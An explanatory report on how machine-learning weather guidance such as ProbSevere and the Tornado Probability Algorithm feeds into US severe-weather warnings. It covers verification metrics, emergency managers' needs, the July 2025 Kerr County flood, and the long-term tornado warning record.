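# Machine-learning severe-weather warnings in emergency management: benchmark scores and operational use

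## How does a severe-weather warning come about, and where does machine learning enter?

A severe-weather warning is an official notice that a dangerous storm, flood or other hazard is occurring or imminent in a defined area. In the United States, local offices of the National Weather Service issue most of these warnings. Its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), runs the satellites and computer models that support them. A watch comes earlier and means only that a hazard is possible in the coming hours. Emergency managers, the officials who prepare a town, county or institution for hazards and direct its response, are among those who act on watches and warnings.

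Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples, now gives forecasters information at several points before they issue a warning. Developers usually report how well such a program scores on past storms. A good score does not by itself mean that a forecast office can warn better with the program or that a county can act on the result. Judging that takes some knowledge of the steps a warning goes through and how the scores are calculated.

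### One storm in North Dakota

On the evening of 27 June 2025, thunderstorms formed along a weak front in North Dakota. *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs what the radars, algorithms and forecasters did that night. A tornado watch had been in force since 5:20 p.m. Central time. The first of the storms that later produced tornadoes appeared on radar at 6:30 p.m.

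Radar shows forecasters where rain and hail are and how fast they are moving toward or away from the antenna, which reveals rotation inside a storm. Satellites show cloud tops growing, and sensors on the ground and on satellites record lightning. Satellite images sometimes give the earliest sign of a storm. *Morning storms in central Texas*, from CIMSS, a satellite research institute in Wisconsin, describes a morning when the detailed physics-based models handled the storms badly. LightningCast, a program that estimates the chance of lightning from satellite images, picked up the growing clouds 15 to 20 minutes before the first flash.

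Forecasters use physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion, to predict what kind of air a storm is moving into. The newest American model for this purpose is the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, which NOAA put into operation on 3 November 2026. It produces a new forecast every hour on a grid of 3-kilometre squares. A companion ensemble (a set of slightly different runs) gives probabilities of local events such as severe hail. In June 2025, forecasters used an older model with the same grid spacing.

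At 6:36 p.m., six minutes after the North Dakota storm appeared, an automated system gave it a 25% chance of producing severe weather within the hour. At 7:00, when the estimate had risen to 65%, the forecast office issued a severe thunderstorm warning. At 7:22 a second algorithm, for tornadoes only, gave a first estimate of 50%, and over the next 20 minutes its estimates mostly stayed between 50% and 70%. The office issued a tornado warning at 7:38, and a spotter reported a tornado at 7:41.

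The first tornado probability therefore came 19 minutes before the tornado, and the warning came 3 minutes before it. Many rotating storms never produce a tornado, and at 7:22 nobody knew whether this one would, so the gap looks like wasted time only in hindsight. Forecasters also have no fixed probability at which they must act. Calhoun and colleagues report that in recent NOAA experiments, forecasters typically issued tornado warnings at probabilities of 25–60% and severe thunderstorm warnings at 40–75%.

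A forecaster who decides to warn draws a polygon around the area the storm is expected to cross and attaches a short text. The National Weather Service's *Severe Thunderstorm Warning* (2026) for northwestern Todd County, South Dakota, issued at 4:02 p.m. on 27 August, is typical. It ran until 5:00 p.m. and placed the storm 23 miles west of the town of Mission, moving southeast at 5 mph. It listed 60 mph gusts and half-dollar-size hail as the hazard, radar as the source, and expected damage to vehicles, roofs, siding and trees. The hazard line gives no percentage, so the county received the decision to warn without any probabilities the forecaster may have had on screen.

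The National Weather Service then sends the warning as coded text. Its *Public Information Statement 26-62* (2026) describes two formats: an older event code, which is still the primary one, and the Common Alerting Protocol, which feeds the federal alert system IPAWS. In September 2026 the service asked for comments on moving entirely to the protocol, because the older code limits how well a message can carry map data. Forecasters also talk to emergency managers in a chat room, often before they issue a warning. Finally, the emergency manager may sound the sirens. In earlier NOAA experiments, emergency managers liked the extra time that probabilities gave them, but they still relied on the yes-or-no warning when deciding whether to sound sirens.

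### Four kinds of machine-learning system

Global AI weather models enter the process earliest, days before a thunderstorm warning, when forecasters are working out which region to worry about. These are neural networks that learn from past weather data to forecast the whole atmosphere. NOAA runs one called the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System. According to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), a new version went into operation on 27 July. Its developers changed the way training penalises errors and fine-tuned the network on four years of NOAA's own atmospheric analyses, partly to reduce the blurring of forecasts at longer lead times. NOAA also runs an ensemble of 31 such forecasts. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that this ensemble needs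 9% of the computing power of the traditional one. How far to trust these models on extreme weather is a separate question.

The next kind of system turns a global forecast of winds, temperature and moisture into the chance of a hazard such as hail. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade to SPC Post Processing for NCEP Models* (2024) introduced GEFS-MLP, which takes NOAA's global physics-based ensemble as its input. It uses a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each grown from a different random sample of past cases, into a probability. It gives separate probabilities for tornadoes, wind and hail out to day three, and a single probability for any severe weather from day three to day eight. It became operational in May 2024, and an upgrade notice from the National Weather Service (2025) kept it in place. Forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center, the Weather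 Service's national office for severe thunderstorms, consult automated estimates of this sort when they write their outlooks, according to CIWRO (2025), a research institute at the University of Oklahoma.

These two kinds can be used in sequence. The University of Oklahoma's *AI-MLP (AI-Machine Learning Probabilities)* feeds global AI forecasts into a severe-weather model and publishes the results with a notice that nobody should use them for decisions.

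Once a storm has formed, ProbSevere, the source of the 25% and 65% in North Dakota, estimates the probability that it will produce severe weather in the next hour. It has separate models for hail of at least an inch, gusts of at least 50 knots (58 mph), tornadoes, and any of the three. The program outlines each storm on the radar mosaic, tracks it, and combines radar, satellite and lightning measurements with model data on the surrounding air. Cintineo and colleagues trained and tested the current version on storms from 2018 to 2023 (*ProbSevere version 3*, 2024). It uses gradient-boosted trees, in which each new decision tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Forecasters had used older versions since 2016, and version 3 became operational in August 2025, according to CIMSS's *ProbSevere v3*. Forecasters see two coloured outlines around the storm, one for any severe weather and one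 for tornadoes. According to CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025), shallow storms and storms with little lightning often get low probabilities, and tracking is poor in long lines of storms.

The narrowest kind is a detector that uses data from a single radar. The Tornado Probability Algorithm (TORP), which produced the tornado percentages in North Dakota, first searches the lowest radar scan for places where the wind changes sharply over a short distance, a sign of rotation. It samples other radar measurements within 2.5 kilometres of each place, adds data on the nearby air, and passes everything to a random forest. Sandmæl and colleagues (2023, *The Tornado Probability Algorithm*) trained it on 166,145 data points from 2011 to 2016 and intended it as a possible replacement for the tornado detector already in the radar network.

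The published record best supports describing TORP as in use but experimental, while the other three are all operational NOAA products. CIWRO (2025) reports that forecasters receive TORP's probabilities in real time and have used them in warning decisions. But Calhoun and colleagues describe a demonstration that ran on research computers and covered ten radars at a time, and in 2025 NOAA's *Software Engineering* page still listed the replacement detector as in development.

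All four produce guidance, and a forecaster decides whether to issue a public warning. The closest to automation is a prototype that Calhoun and colleagues call a warning recommender. It would propose a first-guess area for a severe thunderstorm warning once the storm's probability passed a set level. The default level would be between 40% and 60%, and each forecaster could adjust it with a slider. The prototype is meant to save time on lower-priority storms, and its developers say they do not intend it to replace the forecaster.

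### Counting right and wrong warnings

A verifier scores any of this by sorting every case into one of four categories. As an invented example, suppose a service divides its territory and its year into 10,000 cases, each covering one county for one hour, and severe weather occurs in 50 of them.

| | Event occurred | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 (hits) | 60 (false alarms) | 100 |
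| No warning | 10 (misses) | 9,890 (correct rejections) | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of cases with an event, is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Six measures follow from the table.

| Measure | What it compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (POD) | hits with all events | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| False alarm ratio (FAR) | false alarms with all warnings | 60 / 100 | 60% |
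| False detection rate (POFD) | false alarms with all non-events | 60 / 9,950 | 0.6% |
| Critical success index (CSI) | hits with hits, misses and false alarms together | 40 / 110 | 0.36 |
| Frequency bias | warnings with events | 100 / 50 | 2.0 |
| Warning rate | warnings with all cases | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |

The false alarm ratio and the false detection rate have confusingly similar names and both count false alarms, but the first divides them by the number of warnings and the second by the number of quiet hours. An emergency manager who receives 100 warnings here sees 60 false alarms, a ratio of 60%. A developer who counts quiet hours finds false alarms in only 0.6% of them. Both figures are correct, and they differ about a hundredfold because quiet hours vastly outnumber warnings when events are rare. A system can therefore have a tiny false detection rate and a false alarm ratio that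 most people would call bad.

Quiet hours are also easy to add. If the service included 10,000 more winter hours with no storms and no warnings, the false detection rate and the warning rate would each fall by about half. The detection rate, the false alarm ratio and the CSI would not change, which is why forecasters tend to prefer them. A very low "false positive rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases the developer counted.

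A system that gives probabilities has a separate table for each threshold, the probability at which a warning goes out. For the North Dakota night, Calhoun and colleagues treated every tornado probability of 80% or more as a warning and found a detection rate of 85% and a false alarm ratio of 55%. At a threshold of 90%, detection fell to 53% and the false alarm ratio to 33%. The CSI was a little over 0.4 at both thresholds, but the lower one implies nearly two warnings for every tornado, while the higher one implies fewer warnings than tornadoes.

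### Calibration and discrimination

Probabilities can also be checked for calibration before anyone sets a threshold. If they are well calibrated, about 30% of the storms given a 30% chance of hail will produce it. In Calhoun and colleagues' evaluation, automated tornado probabilities from June 2023 to April 2025 were too high at every level. Some of the excess may not be real, because the evaluation relied on storm reports and counted an unreported tornado as no tornado.

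Discrimination is the ability to tell events from non-events, even if the probabilities assigned to them are inaccurate. Of the data points used to train TORP, 10.4% came from tornadoes. A program that assigned a 10.4% probability to every point would be perfectly calibrated on that set but useless, because it would rate a tornado and a harmless swirl the same. If a program instead assigned 90% to each tornadic point and 80% to each of the others, it would be badly calibrated, but a forecaster who issued warnings only above 85% would make no mistakes on that set.

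Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. For one set of its guidance, the Storm Prediction Center took two model probabilities at each point on the map, one for rotating storms and one for favourable atmospheric conditions. It then replaced each pair with how often hazards had been reported within 25 miles when the models gave those same two values in the past. (One of the two ensembles involved was due for retirement in autumn 2026, under the National Weather Service's *Termination of the NAM, SREF, HREF, HiresW, and NAM MOS* (2026).) This method needs only a long enough record, but it cannot help a system that gives tornadoes and harmless storms the same values.

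### Consistency, quality and value

All these measures compare forecasts with events. The meteorologist Allan Murphy argued that this covers only one of the ways a forecast can be good, and *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) builds its test set for weather models around his scheme. A forecast has consistency if it matches the forecaster's best judgement. Someone who believes the chance of a tornado is 30% but announces 60%, for fear of a miss, has given an inconsistent forecast even if the tornado comes. Quality, which includes the POD, the CSI and calibration, is how well forecasts match observations. Value is the benefit somebody gets from using the forecast.

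Quality and value tend to rise together, so people easily confuse them. McGovern and colleagues point out that higher quality does not automatically bring higher value, because an accurate forecast may be irrelevant to a given user, and a forecast that nobody uses has very little value however small its errors. To address this, they score models on quantities more closely tied to harm. For heat waves, they include the error in the daily minimum temperature, because people who cannot cool down at night are more likely to die. This is a better measure than global average error, but it still compares forecasts with observations, so in Murphy's terms it measures quality. Value depends on what a particular person can do with the forecast in the time available. The North Dakota tornado warning closely matched the tornado, but it would have given only 3 minutes to a hospital that needed 20 to move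 patients away from windows.

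## What do emergency managers and weather services need from a warning?

An emergency manager has fewer options as a storm gets closer. A county can change its staff roster and move rescue boats three days ahead, but with ten minutes' notice it can sound sirens and send phone alerts, and people have to shelter wherever they are. These decisions need different information, so a forecast that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

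### Decisions at different lead times

| Lead time | Typical decisions | Place | Time | Severity and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Change rosters, position crews and equipment | A region or group of counties | Which day, and whether at night | A rough chance of a damaging event, and how bad it could get |
| Hours | Close schools, cancel events, open shelters | A county or part of one | Start and end, to within an hour or two | The chance of exceeding a level that matters at the site |
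| Minutes | Sound sirens, send phone alerts, move people to shelter or higher ground | A town, a campsite, a stretch of river | Minutes until arrival | A clear yes or no, plus the severity if it changes what people should do |

Managers can base early decisions on vague forecasts because most of these decisions are easy to reverse. For example, a crew waiting in the wrong county can drive to the right one. The decision to close a school depends much more on timing, since a storm that arrives two hours earlier than forecast may catch children on their buses. Managers also want to avoid needless closures, which is one reason they want a probability at this stage.

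The wind speed that matters to an emergency manager often differs from the official threshold for severe weather. In *Temporal and Spatial Aspects of Emergency Manager Use*, LaDue, Karstens and colleagues give the example of a large outdoor event, where a manager might act on a 30% chance of winds that are below the severe threshold but strong enough to damage tents. On another day, the same manager might wait for 60%. ProbSevere is of little help in the tent example because its wind model estimates only the chance of gusts of 58 mph or more.

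Some managers work under legal documents that prescribe an action at a set threshold, while others have discretion. They also monitor different areas. City and county officials in the study watched their own jurisdiction and whatever was upstream of it. A National Guard participant had to consider facilities across a state, and a state health official had to consider which hospitals people could still reach.

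### What emergency managers did with probabilities

Much of the direct evidence comes from NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed, where forecasters try new tools on live storms and on archived ones replayed as if live. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes four years of trials with 30 forecasters and, from the second year, a total of 27 emergency managers. The forecasters outlined storms and gave each one a probability and a projected path. In another room, the emergency managers followed these forecasts on a web map, thought aloud, and made simulated decisions such as sounding sirens or moving staff.

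Calhoun and colleagues report that managers in these trials liked the extra lead time but still relied on the yes-or-no warning for sirens. One likely reason is that a siren is either on or off. A manager who sounds it at a 40% probability must also defend that choice without the backing of an official warning from the weather service. Probabilities therefore seem most useful for the steps before the siren, such as calling in staff or telephoning a school.

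These were small trials in which no one was at risk. Karstens and colleagues recruited managers from jurisdictions of many sizes but caution that the findings may not hold for all emergency managers. The LaDue study's 11 managers were the 2016 participants in the same trials, so it does not add an independent sample.

In both 2015 and 2016, participants asked every week for a short written discussion from the forecaster to go with the percentage. They wanted to know where the threat was, whether it was growing, and which storm the forecaster thought most likely to produce a tornado. One manager told LaDue and colleagues that the discussion "either defends or discounts the probability". Some participants were also unsure what area a probability covered. This ambiguity is serious because if a storm has a 30% chance of producing a tornado somewhere along a 20-mile path, the chance for any one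 street is far smaller.

Managers also look for confirmation from someone on the ground, which can mislead them. One simulation replayed an evening in Alabama in March 2016. At 7:33 p.m. a county manager passed on a police report of a tornado in Ardmore, and a minute later sounded the sirens there. At 7:37 the group learned that the police had relayed something they saw on Twitter. The photograph behind it came from about 32 miles away and did not show a tornado. Participants agreed that this kind of confusion was normal in their work.

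### Stable messages, nearby storms and severity

A probability that jumps around is hard to act on even if it is right on average. ProbSevere sometimes splits a line of storms and then rejoins it. The centre of the tracked storm then shifts abruptly, and the software can register the shift as storm movement. Calhoun and colleagues smooth the position and shape over several updates, then project the storm forward to offset the delay from smoothing.

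The tornado probabilities had a similar problem. About 35% of forecasters' negative comments on them concerned gaps in coverage or detections that dropped out or shifted. One forecaster saw areas of 20% and 40% probability disappear and then return in roughly the same place. An emergency manager could easily mistake such a gap for an all-clear, yet it would barely change a detection rate or CSI calculated over many storms.

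People just outside a warning need information too. Forecasters told the developers that officials in the chat room were always asking whether a warning would be extended to their county or town. The projected paths, which run 60 minutes ahead for severe weather and 30 for tornadoes, gave forecasters a firmer basis than intuition for answering. Inside a warning, a town can be warned about a storm that misses it, because warned areas are much larger than the projected paths. A city manager in the LaDue study had learned "real quick" not to raise false alarms.

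The probability of an event also doesn't measure how severe it would be. The Storm Prediction Center's outlooks already gave the chance that a tornado, large hail or damaging wind would occur near a point. In February 2026 the center added Conditional Intensity information, which describes how strong the hazard is likely to be if it occurs.

In a hypothetical example, two days each have a 10% chance of a tornado near a town. If a tornado forms, the chance that it is violent is 2% on the first day and 20% on the second. The overall chance of a violent tornado is therefore 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% on the first day and 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% on the second. A hospital might reasonably call in extra surgeons only on the second day, though the chance of a tornado is the same on both. Because the 20% is conditional on a tornado forming, a violent tornado remains unlikely even on the second day.

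### What a forecast office needs

A forecast office has its own requirements, including speed, before it can pass anything on. Calhoun and colleagues' system produces new probabilities every two minutes, although the radars it uses refresh at different rates. The experimental Warn-on-Forecast System, a physics-based ensemble, starts a new forecast every 30 minutes and looks three to six hours ahead. That suits the hours between a watch and a warning, but a tornado can form and dissipate between two runs.

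The system also has to be running when storms arrive. Calhoun and colleagues left slowdowns, errors and outages out of their scoring to measure performance under optimal conditions. This is fair to the algorithm, but forecasters have to issue warnings during outages too. The omission may also overstate the system's performance on the days that matter most. Under heavy load, which can come from storms over a wide area, the software stops processing storms with low probabilities, raising its cut-off from 5% to above 30% in very extreme cases. Calhoun and colleagues excluded every period with a raised cut-off when they scored the severe-weather probabilities.

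Forecasters need to see why a probability is high, because some high probabilities are wrong for simple reasons. The tornado algorithm can misclassify wind farms as rotation, for example. A forecaster who can trace a 60% probability to a group of turbines will dismiss it, but one who sees only the percentage must either trust it or ignore it. Karstens and colleagues note that forecasters have traditionally used such algorithms as a safety net that prompts them to go back and examine the radar data if time permits.

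Forecasters often have little time. Wilson, Burke and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Exploration of Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance for NWS Forecast Operations*, tested the Warn-on-Forecast System with 16 forecasters over four weeks. The participants saw many uses for it but raised concerns about the training it would require and the difficulty of trusting new guidance. In a pilot run, issuing warnings took so much work that the researchers gave that task to an additional forecaster, so the main experiment cannot show whether one person could study the new guidance and issue warnings at the same time.

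Real shifts can be more thinly staffed than that. From 2 a.m. to 7 a.m. on 4 July 2025, two lead meteorologists staffed the Austin/San Antonio forecast office, which covers 33 counties. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026), both considered this staffing sufficient, both at the time and in hindsight. The review's logs show that between 3:19 and 5:34 a.m. the office issued eight warnings or updates for Kerr County alone and made seven phone calls to its officials. Any new tool would have had to be useful enough to justify the time it took from this work.

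### The Texas Hill Country flood of July 2025

That night the Guadalupe River flooded the Texas Hill Country. At least 135 people died in the region, 117 of them in Kerr County. The dead included 25 campers, two counsellors and the co-executive director of Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp near Hunt. The timeline below draws on the inspector general's record, county officials' testimony as reported by The Texas Tribune (2025), and the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026). All times are Central.

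| Time | Weather service | River and local response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July, 1:18 p.m. | Issues a flood watch for eight counties, with no phone alert | |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | Issues a flash flood warning for central Kerr County, including Hunt, with a phone alert | |
| 2:53 a.m. | | A caller from an inn near Camp Mystic reports high water |
| About 3:00 a.m. | | River reaches flood stage at Hunt; Camp Mystic's director decides to evacuate |
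| 3:19 and 3:33 a.m. | Issues river flood warnings for Hunt and Kerrville, forecasting moderate flooding, with no phone alerts | |
| 3:38–3:43 a.m. | Phones the county's emergency coordinator twice and the sheriff's office three times | Nobody answers, or the line drops |
| 4:03 a.m. | Declares a flash flood emergency around Hunt, with a phone alert | |
| 4:22 a.m. | | A fire chief requests a local phone alert; it goes out about 40 minutes after approval |
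| 5:10 a.m. | | Gauge at Hunt gives its last reading, 37.52 feet |
| 5:34 a.m. | Declares an emergency from Hunt through Kerrville, the first phone alert for Kerrville | The county coordinator has just woken |
| About 6:00 a.m. | | River reaches flood stage at Kerrville |

The forecasters identified the hazard, the area and the night, but they underestimated the severity. The first warning came 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage at Hunt, compared with a national goal of 65 minutes. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the afternoon watch predicted up to 7 inches of rain in isolated spots, and that as much as 12 inches fell. That evening a forecaster at the national Weather Prediction Center wrote to colleagues of "concerning trends" and rain of more than 3 inches an hour, according to The Kerr County Lead, a local news outlet. Yet at 3:19 a.m. the local office still expected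 only moderate flooding at Hunt. It raised the forecast to major flooding at 4:00, and the river then broke a record set in 1932.

Part of the problem was sparse and delayed river data. The South Fork of the Guadalupe had no river gauge upstream of Hunt, and readings from the existing gauges came every 15 minutes, with a delay of 6 or 7 minutes. The forecasters had phoned the sheriff's office partly to find out what was happening on the ground.

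The problem was different in Kerrville, about 9.5 miles downstream of Hunt, where a forecast came in good time but most people who were asleep had no way of receiving it. At 3:33 a.m., the office forecast moderate flooding there, nearly two and a half hours before the river reached flood stage. But river flood warnings do not set off phones, broadcast alerts or weather radio, and the first phone alert came 26 minutes before flood stage.

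NOAA objected to judging the service on single locations, noting that the office's lead time averaged 99 minutes across 43 flash floods from 2 to 6 July. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that an average hides differences between communities. The inspector general's objection is stronger for an emergency manager, because longer lead times elsewhere gave people in Kerrville no extra time to act.

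The county's leaders did not receive the warnings in time. The county judge, who heads emergency management, was asleep at a house outside the county. The emergency coordinator was ill at home, and the legislative committees found that nobody was standing in for him. The coordinator testified that the data had given "no clear indicator that a catastrophic flood was imminent". That fairly describes the afternoon forecast, but he slept through the stronger warnings that followed. The forecast office's job of liaising with local officials was vacant, though its staff told investigators that this had made no difference that night.

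A state official had told the coordinator in Kendall County, downstream, to expect heavy rain overnight and to pay attention to campgrounds and RV parks. The Texas Tribune reports that the coordinator was up at midnight, kept in touch with the sheriff's office and opened the emergency operations centre at 4 a.m. Neither Kendall nor Kerr had a flash flood warning by midnight, but only Kendall had somebody awake. The comparison is not entirely fair to Kerr, because the flood reached Kendall later, which gave it more time.

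People at Camp Mystic were awake but did not move the children in time. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees found that around 1:45 a.m. the director, Dick Eastland, woke his son to help secure boats and equipment, and that the two saw no danger to the cabins. The evacuation began shortly after 3:00, by vehicle, with the three cabins closest to the river. The committees concluded that all the campers could have walked to higher ground between the 1:14 warning and the start of the evacuation. The camp's written plan told campers to shelter in place during a flood, and staff knew of no water level at which they should abandon that plan. Frequent earlier warnings are unlikely to explain the delay, because the state climatologist counted only two flash flood warnings for the camp during its summer seasons between October 2007 and July 2025.

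The wording of the phone alerts may have made things worse. The 1:14 alert told people to stay off the roads unless they were escaping "an area subject to flooding" or had been ordered to evacuate. The 3:35 alert, which extended the warning, was identical except for its expiry time, although several more inches of rain had fallen. From 3:35 the full text of the warning told people to move to higher ground, but none of the five main phone alerts up to 6:06 a.m. did. Someone in a riverside cabin had to work out from "an area subject to flooding" that the alert meant they should leave at once.

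With better predictions of rainfall and river levels, forecasters might have issued the 4:03 emergency earlier and Kerrville might have received an earlier phone alert, but better predictions could not have woken the coordinator or given the camp an evacuation plan. Inside Climate News' *Another Round of Floods Devastates Texas Hill Country* (2026) reports that officials credited improved emergency systems with helping when floods struck the area again in July 2026. This is weak evidence of how much the changes achieved, because it is the officials' own assessment of a different storm.

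## How often are today's warnings wrong, and what does a false alarm cost?

The forecasters in the Texas Hill Country predicted the right hazard but underestimated its size, an error that a count of hits and misses would not show. Tornado warnings are easier to score, because a tornado either touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force or it doesn't. Graham (2026), the Weather Service's director, reports in *From Vision to Value* that the service issued only 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, compared with 23,434 severe thunderstorm warnings and 5,230 flash flood warnings. But the record of tornado warnings goes back to 1986, which makes it the natural baseline for an automated system. The baseline is not purely human, since forecasters have had some automated guidance for years.

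Most tornado warnings are false alarms. *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (Wolff, Goodnight and colleagues, 2025) gives a false alarm ratio of 0.69 for all tornado warnings. If that ratio held in 2025, about 2,080 of the year's warnings had no tornado, or nearly six a day.

### The record since 1986

*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) sorts the tornadoes of 1986 to 2016 by when the warning came. The last two columns of the table below are averages of the paper's yearly figures.

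| When the warning came | 1986 | 2008–2011 | 2012–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before touchdown | 26% | 66% | 53% |
| After touchdown, while the tornado was on the ground | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| Never | 66% | 25% | 35% |

The middle row causes much confusion. Brotzge (2013) reports that about 75% of tornadoes have had advance warning since 2003. Brooks and Correia's figures for 2003 to 2011 average 67%, or 76% if tornadoes already on the ground when the warning was issued are included. A developer who compares a new detector with "the human detection rate" needs to know which of these two figures that rate is.

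Average lead time also depends on whether tornadoes without advance warning are counted. For tornadoes with advance warning, Brooks and Correia found an average of 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011, with almost no difference between weak and strong tornadoes, and 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016. Counting the others as zero, as the official figure did until 2007, lowers the average to about 13 minutes at the 2011 detection rate and about 8 minutes for the later period.

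The official lead-time figure now follows a third definition. The Commerce Department's inspector general hired the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, to evaluate the National Weather Service's tornado warnings. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) explains that since fiscal year 2008 the service has divided each tornado into one-minute segments and averaged the lead time over all of them. One tornado near Dallas in December 2022 lasted 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after touchdown. Its first seven segments count as zero, and the remaining ten have lead times of 0 to 9 minutes. These add up to 45 minutes, which gives an average of 2.65 minutes over the 17 segments. So a warning that came too late for the first people in the tornado's path was still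 recorded with a positive lead time. Public documents kept the old definition beside the new numbers, and this mismatch overstated performance by an average of 0.85 minutes, or 12%.

The service's current goals are a detection rate of at least 72%, a lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. Bewley and colleagues report that it met the false alarm goal in nine of the 12 years to fiscal 2022, but had not met either of the other two goals since 2011. Results varied widely among local offices, even those with similar numbers of tornadoes, and the evaluators could not explain why. *New rating system developed to improve tornado warnings* (Norman, 2021) reports on research that found lower detection and more false alarms at night than would be expected from the weather conditions alone.

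### How the service cut false alarms, and what it gave up

The false alarm ratio fell slowly at first. Claims Journal (2017) reported a national ratio of about 76% in the decade before May 2007 and 73% in the decade after. It credited a change in October 2007, when forecasters stopped warning whole counties and began warning smaller areas around the storm's expected path, but Brooks and Correia found no significant change in performance at that point. Smaller areas spare many people a needless warning, but most of that benefit doesn't show up in the false alarm ratio, which is based on the number of warnings rather than the number of people warned.

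After a run of deadly tornadoes in spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, official reviews called for fewer false alarms. The sharper change followed in 2012, when forecasters began to demand stronger evidence before they warned and the default length of a warning dropped from 45 to 30 minutes. The false alarm ratio fell, but so did the detection rate and the lead time.

Brooks and Correia explain this with signal detection theory. In their model, each storm gives the forecaster a certain weight of evidence, which tends to be higher for storms that will produce a tornado, though the two groups overlap. Better radar or better science separates the groups further and improves warnings without a trade-off. Changing how much evidence triggers a warning only trades missed tornadoes for false alarms, or the reverse. Near the 2008 to 2011 false alarm ratio of about 75%, the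 model predicts that lowering the ratio by one percentage point in this way would lower the detection rate by roughly two points.

Several facts support their view that the threshold changed in 2012 while skill stayed about the same. The critical success index hardly changed. Differences in tornado strength explained less than a tenth of the drop in detection. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which come from the same offices but had attracted no such complaints, showed little or no change that year. Bewley and colleagues cite the threshold explanation but could not establish the cause. Shorter warnings must also account for some of the loss, because a tornado that forms 35 minutes after a 30-minute warning is issued counts as a miss and the warning as a false alarm, whereas a longer warning could have counted as a hit.

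Suppose there are 100 tornadoes and each successful warning covers one of them. At the earlier rates (66% detection and a 75% false alarm ratio), forecasters issue 264 warnings, of which 198 are false alarms. At the later rates (53% and 69%), they issue about 171, of which 118 are false alarms. That is 80 fewer false alarms, but 13 more tornadoes arrive without advance warning, so forecasters avoid about six false alarms for each additional tornado they miss. Most of the additional missed tornadoes were weak, rated EF0 or EF1 on the Enhanced Fujita scale, which classifies tornadoes by damage from EF0 to EF5.

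One office appears to have reduced false alarms without missing more tornadoes. The National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011* compares the Birmingham, Alabama, office before and after that month. Its false alarm ratio fell from 83.0% to 58.3%, while detection stayed at 70.6% and lead time fell by 9 seconds. The forecasters had studied which rotating storms produce tornadoes in Alabama and found, for instance, that tornadoes were more likely when the cloud base was about 2,300 to 2,600 feet above the ground. They also had better radar data. In terms of signal detection theory, they had become better at distinguishing storms that produce tornadoes from those that don't.

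The office made this comparison itself, and the later period includes only 94 tornadoes. The office also started with a worse ratio than the national one, so some improvement was likely anyway. Still, warnings per tornado fell from 3.3 to 1.4 with no loss of detection, which is hard to explain by luck alone. Machine learning would need to deliver the same kind of gain, with fewer false alarms and no more missed tornadoes. A program that only trades one for the other adds nothing, because an office can already do that by telling its forecasters to warn more or less readily.

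### Tornado emergencies

The service's highest tier of tornado warning, the tornado emergency, is almost never a false alarm. Forecasters issue it for storms that threaten catastrophic damage. Wolff and colleagues checked all 89 tornado emergencies issued from 2014 to 2023 against the tornado record. Only three had no tornado, a false alarm ratio of 0.03.

The main reason is that the guidelines call for a tornado confirmed by a reliable observer or by debris on radar. Nearly half of the emergencies were upgrades of warnings already in force. An emergency is therefore much easier to get right than an ordinary warning, which has to be issued before anyone has seen a tornado. The false-alarm ratio for emergencies is a poor measure of how well forecasters, or a program, could predict tornadoes.

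Predicting a catastrophe is harder, and the result depends on where one draws the line.

| What counts as the event | False alarm ratio | Share of such tornadoes that had an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any tornado | 0.03 | Not the purpose |
| EF3 or stronger | 0.30 | 23% |
| EF4 or stronger | 0.69 | 55% |

By the strictest definition, tornado emergencies have the same false alarm ratio as ordinary tornado warnings. Wolff and colleagues still consider these results a remarkable achievement, because judging a tornado's strength as it happens is much harder than detecting it. Only a handful of the emergencies met both suggested numerical thresholds, one for rotation on radar and one for the surrounding air, so forecasters seem to rely on their own judgement when issuing them.

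All three false alarms came from a single storm in northern Arkansas on 16 April 2022, more than 150 kilometres from the nearest radar. Strong straight-line winds and poor visibility probably led people to report tornado damage that wasn't there. Requiring confirmation keeps false alarms rare only when the confirmation is reliable, and it was unreliable in the Ardmore case too.

### What people pay for acting on a false alarm

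A false alarm has direct costs only when people follow the warning. A factory may stop its line, a shop may lose an afternoon's trade, or a school may keep children in the corridor past the end of the day. Evacuation costs more than sheltering. Residents who resist evacuating mention travel expenses, dangerous roads, inconvenience and looting, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

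Monetary estimates are scarce. In 2018 Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated the monetary cost of the two kinds of error, although they cite a 2010 paper by Sutter and Erickson on the time the public loses to tornado warnings. Estimates of the benefits of forecasting are easier to find. Graham, for example, credits forecast accuracy with saving airlines and their customers over $30 billion a year, but those savings come mainly from better scheduling and don't help estimate the cost of an unneeded warning.

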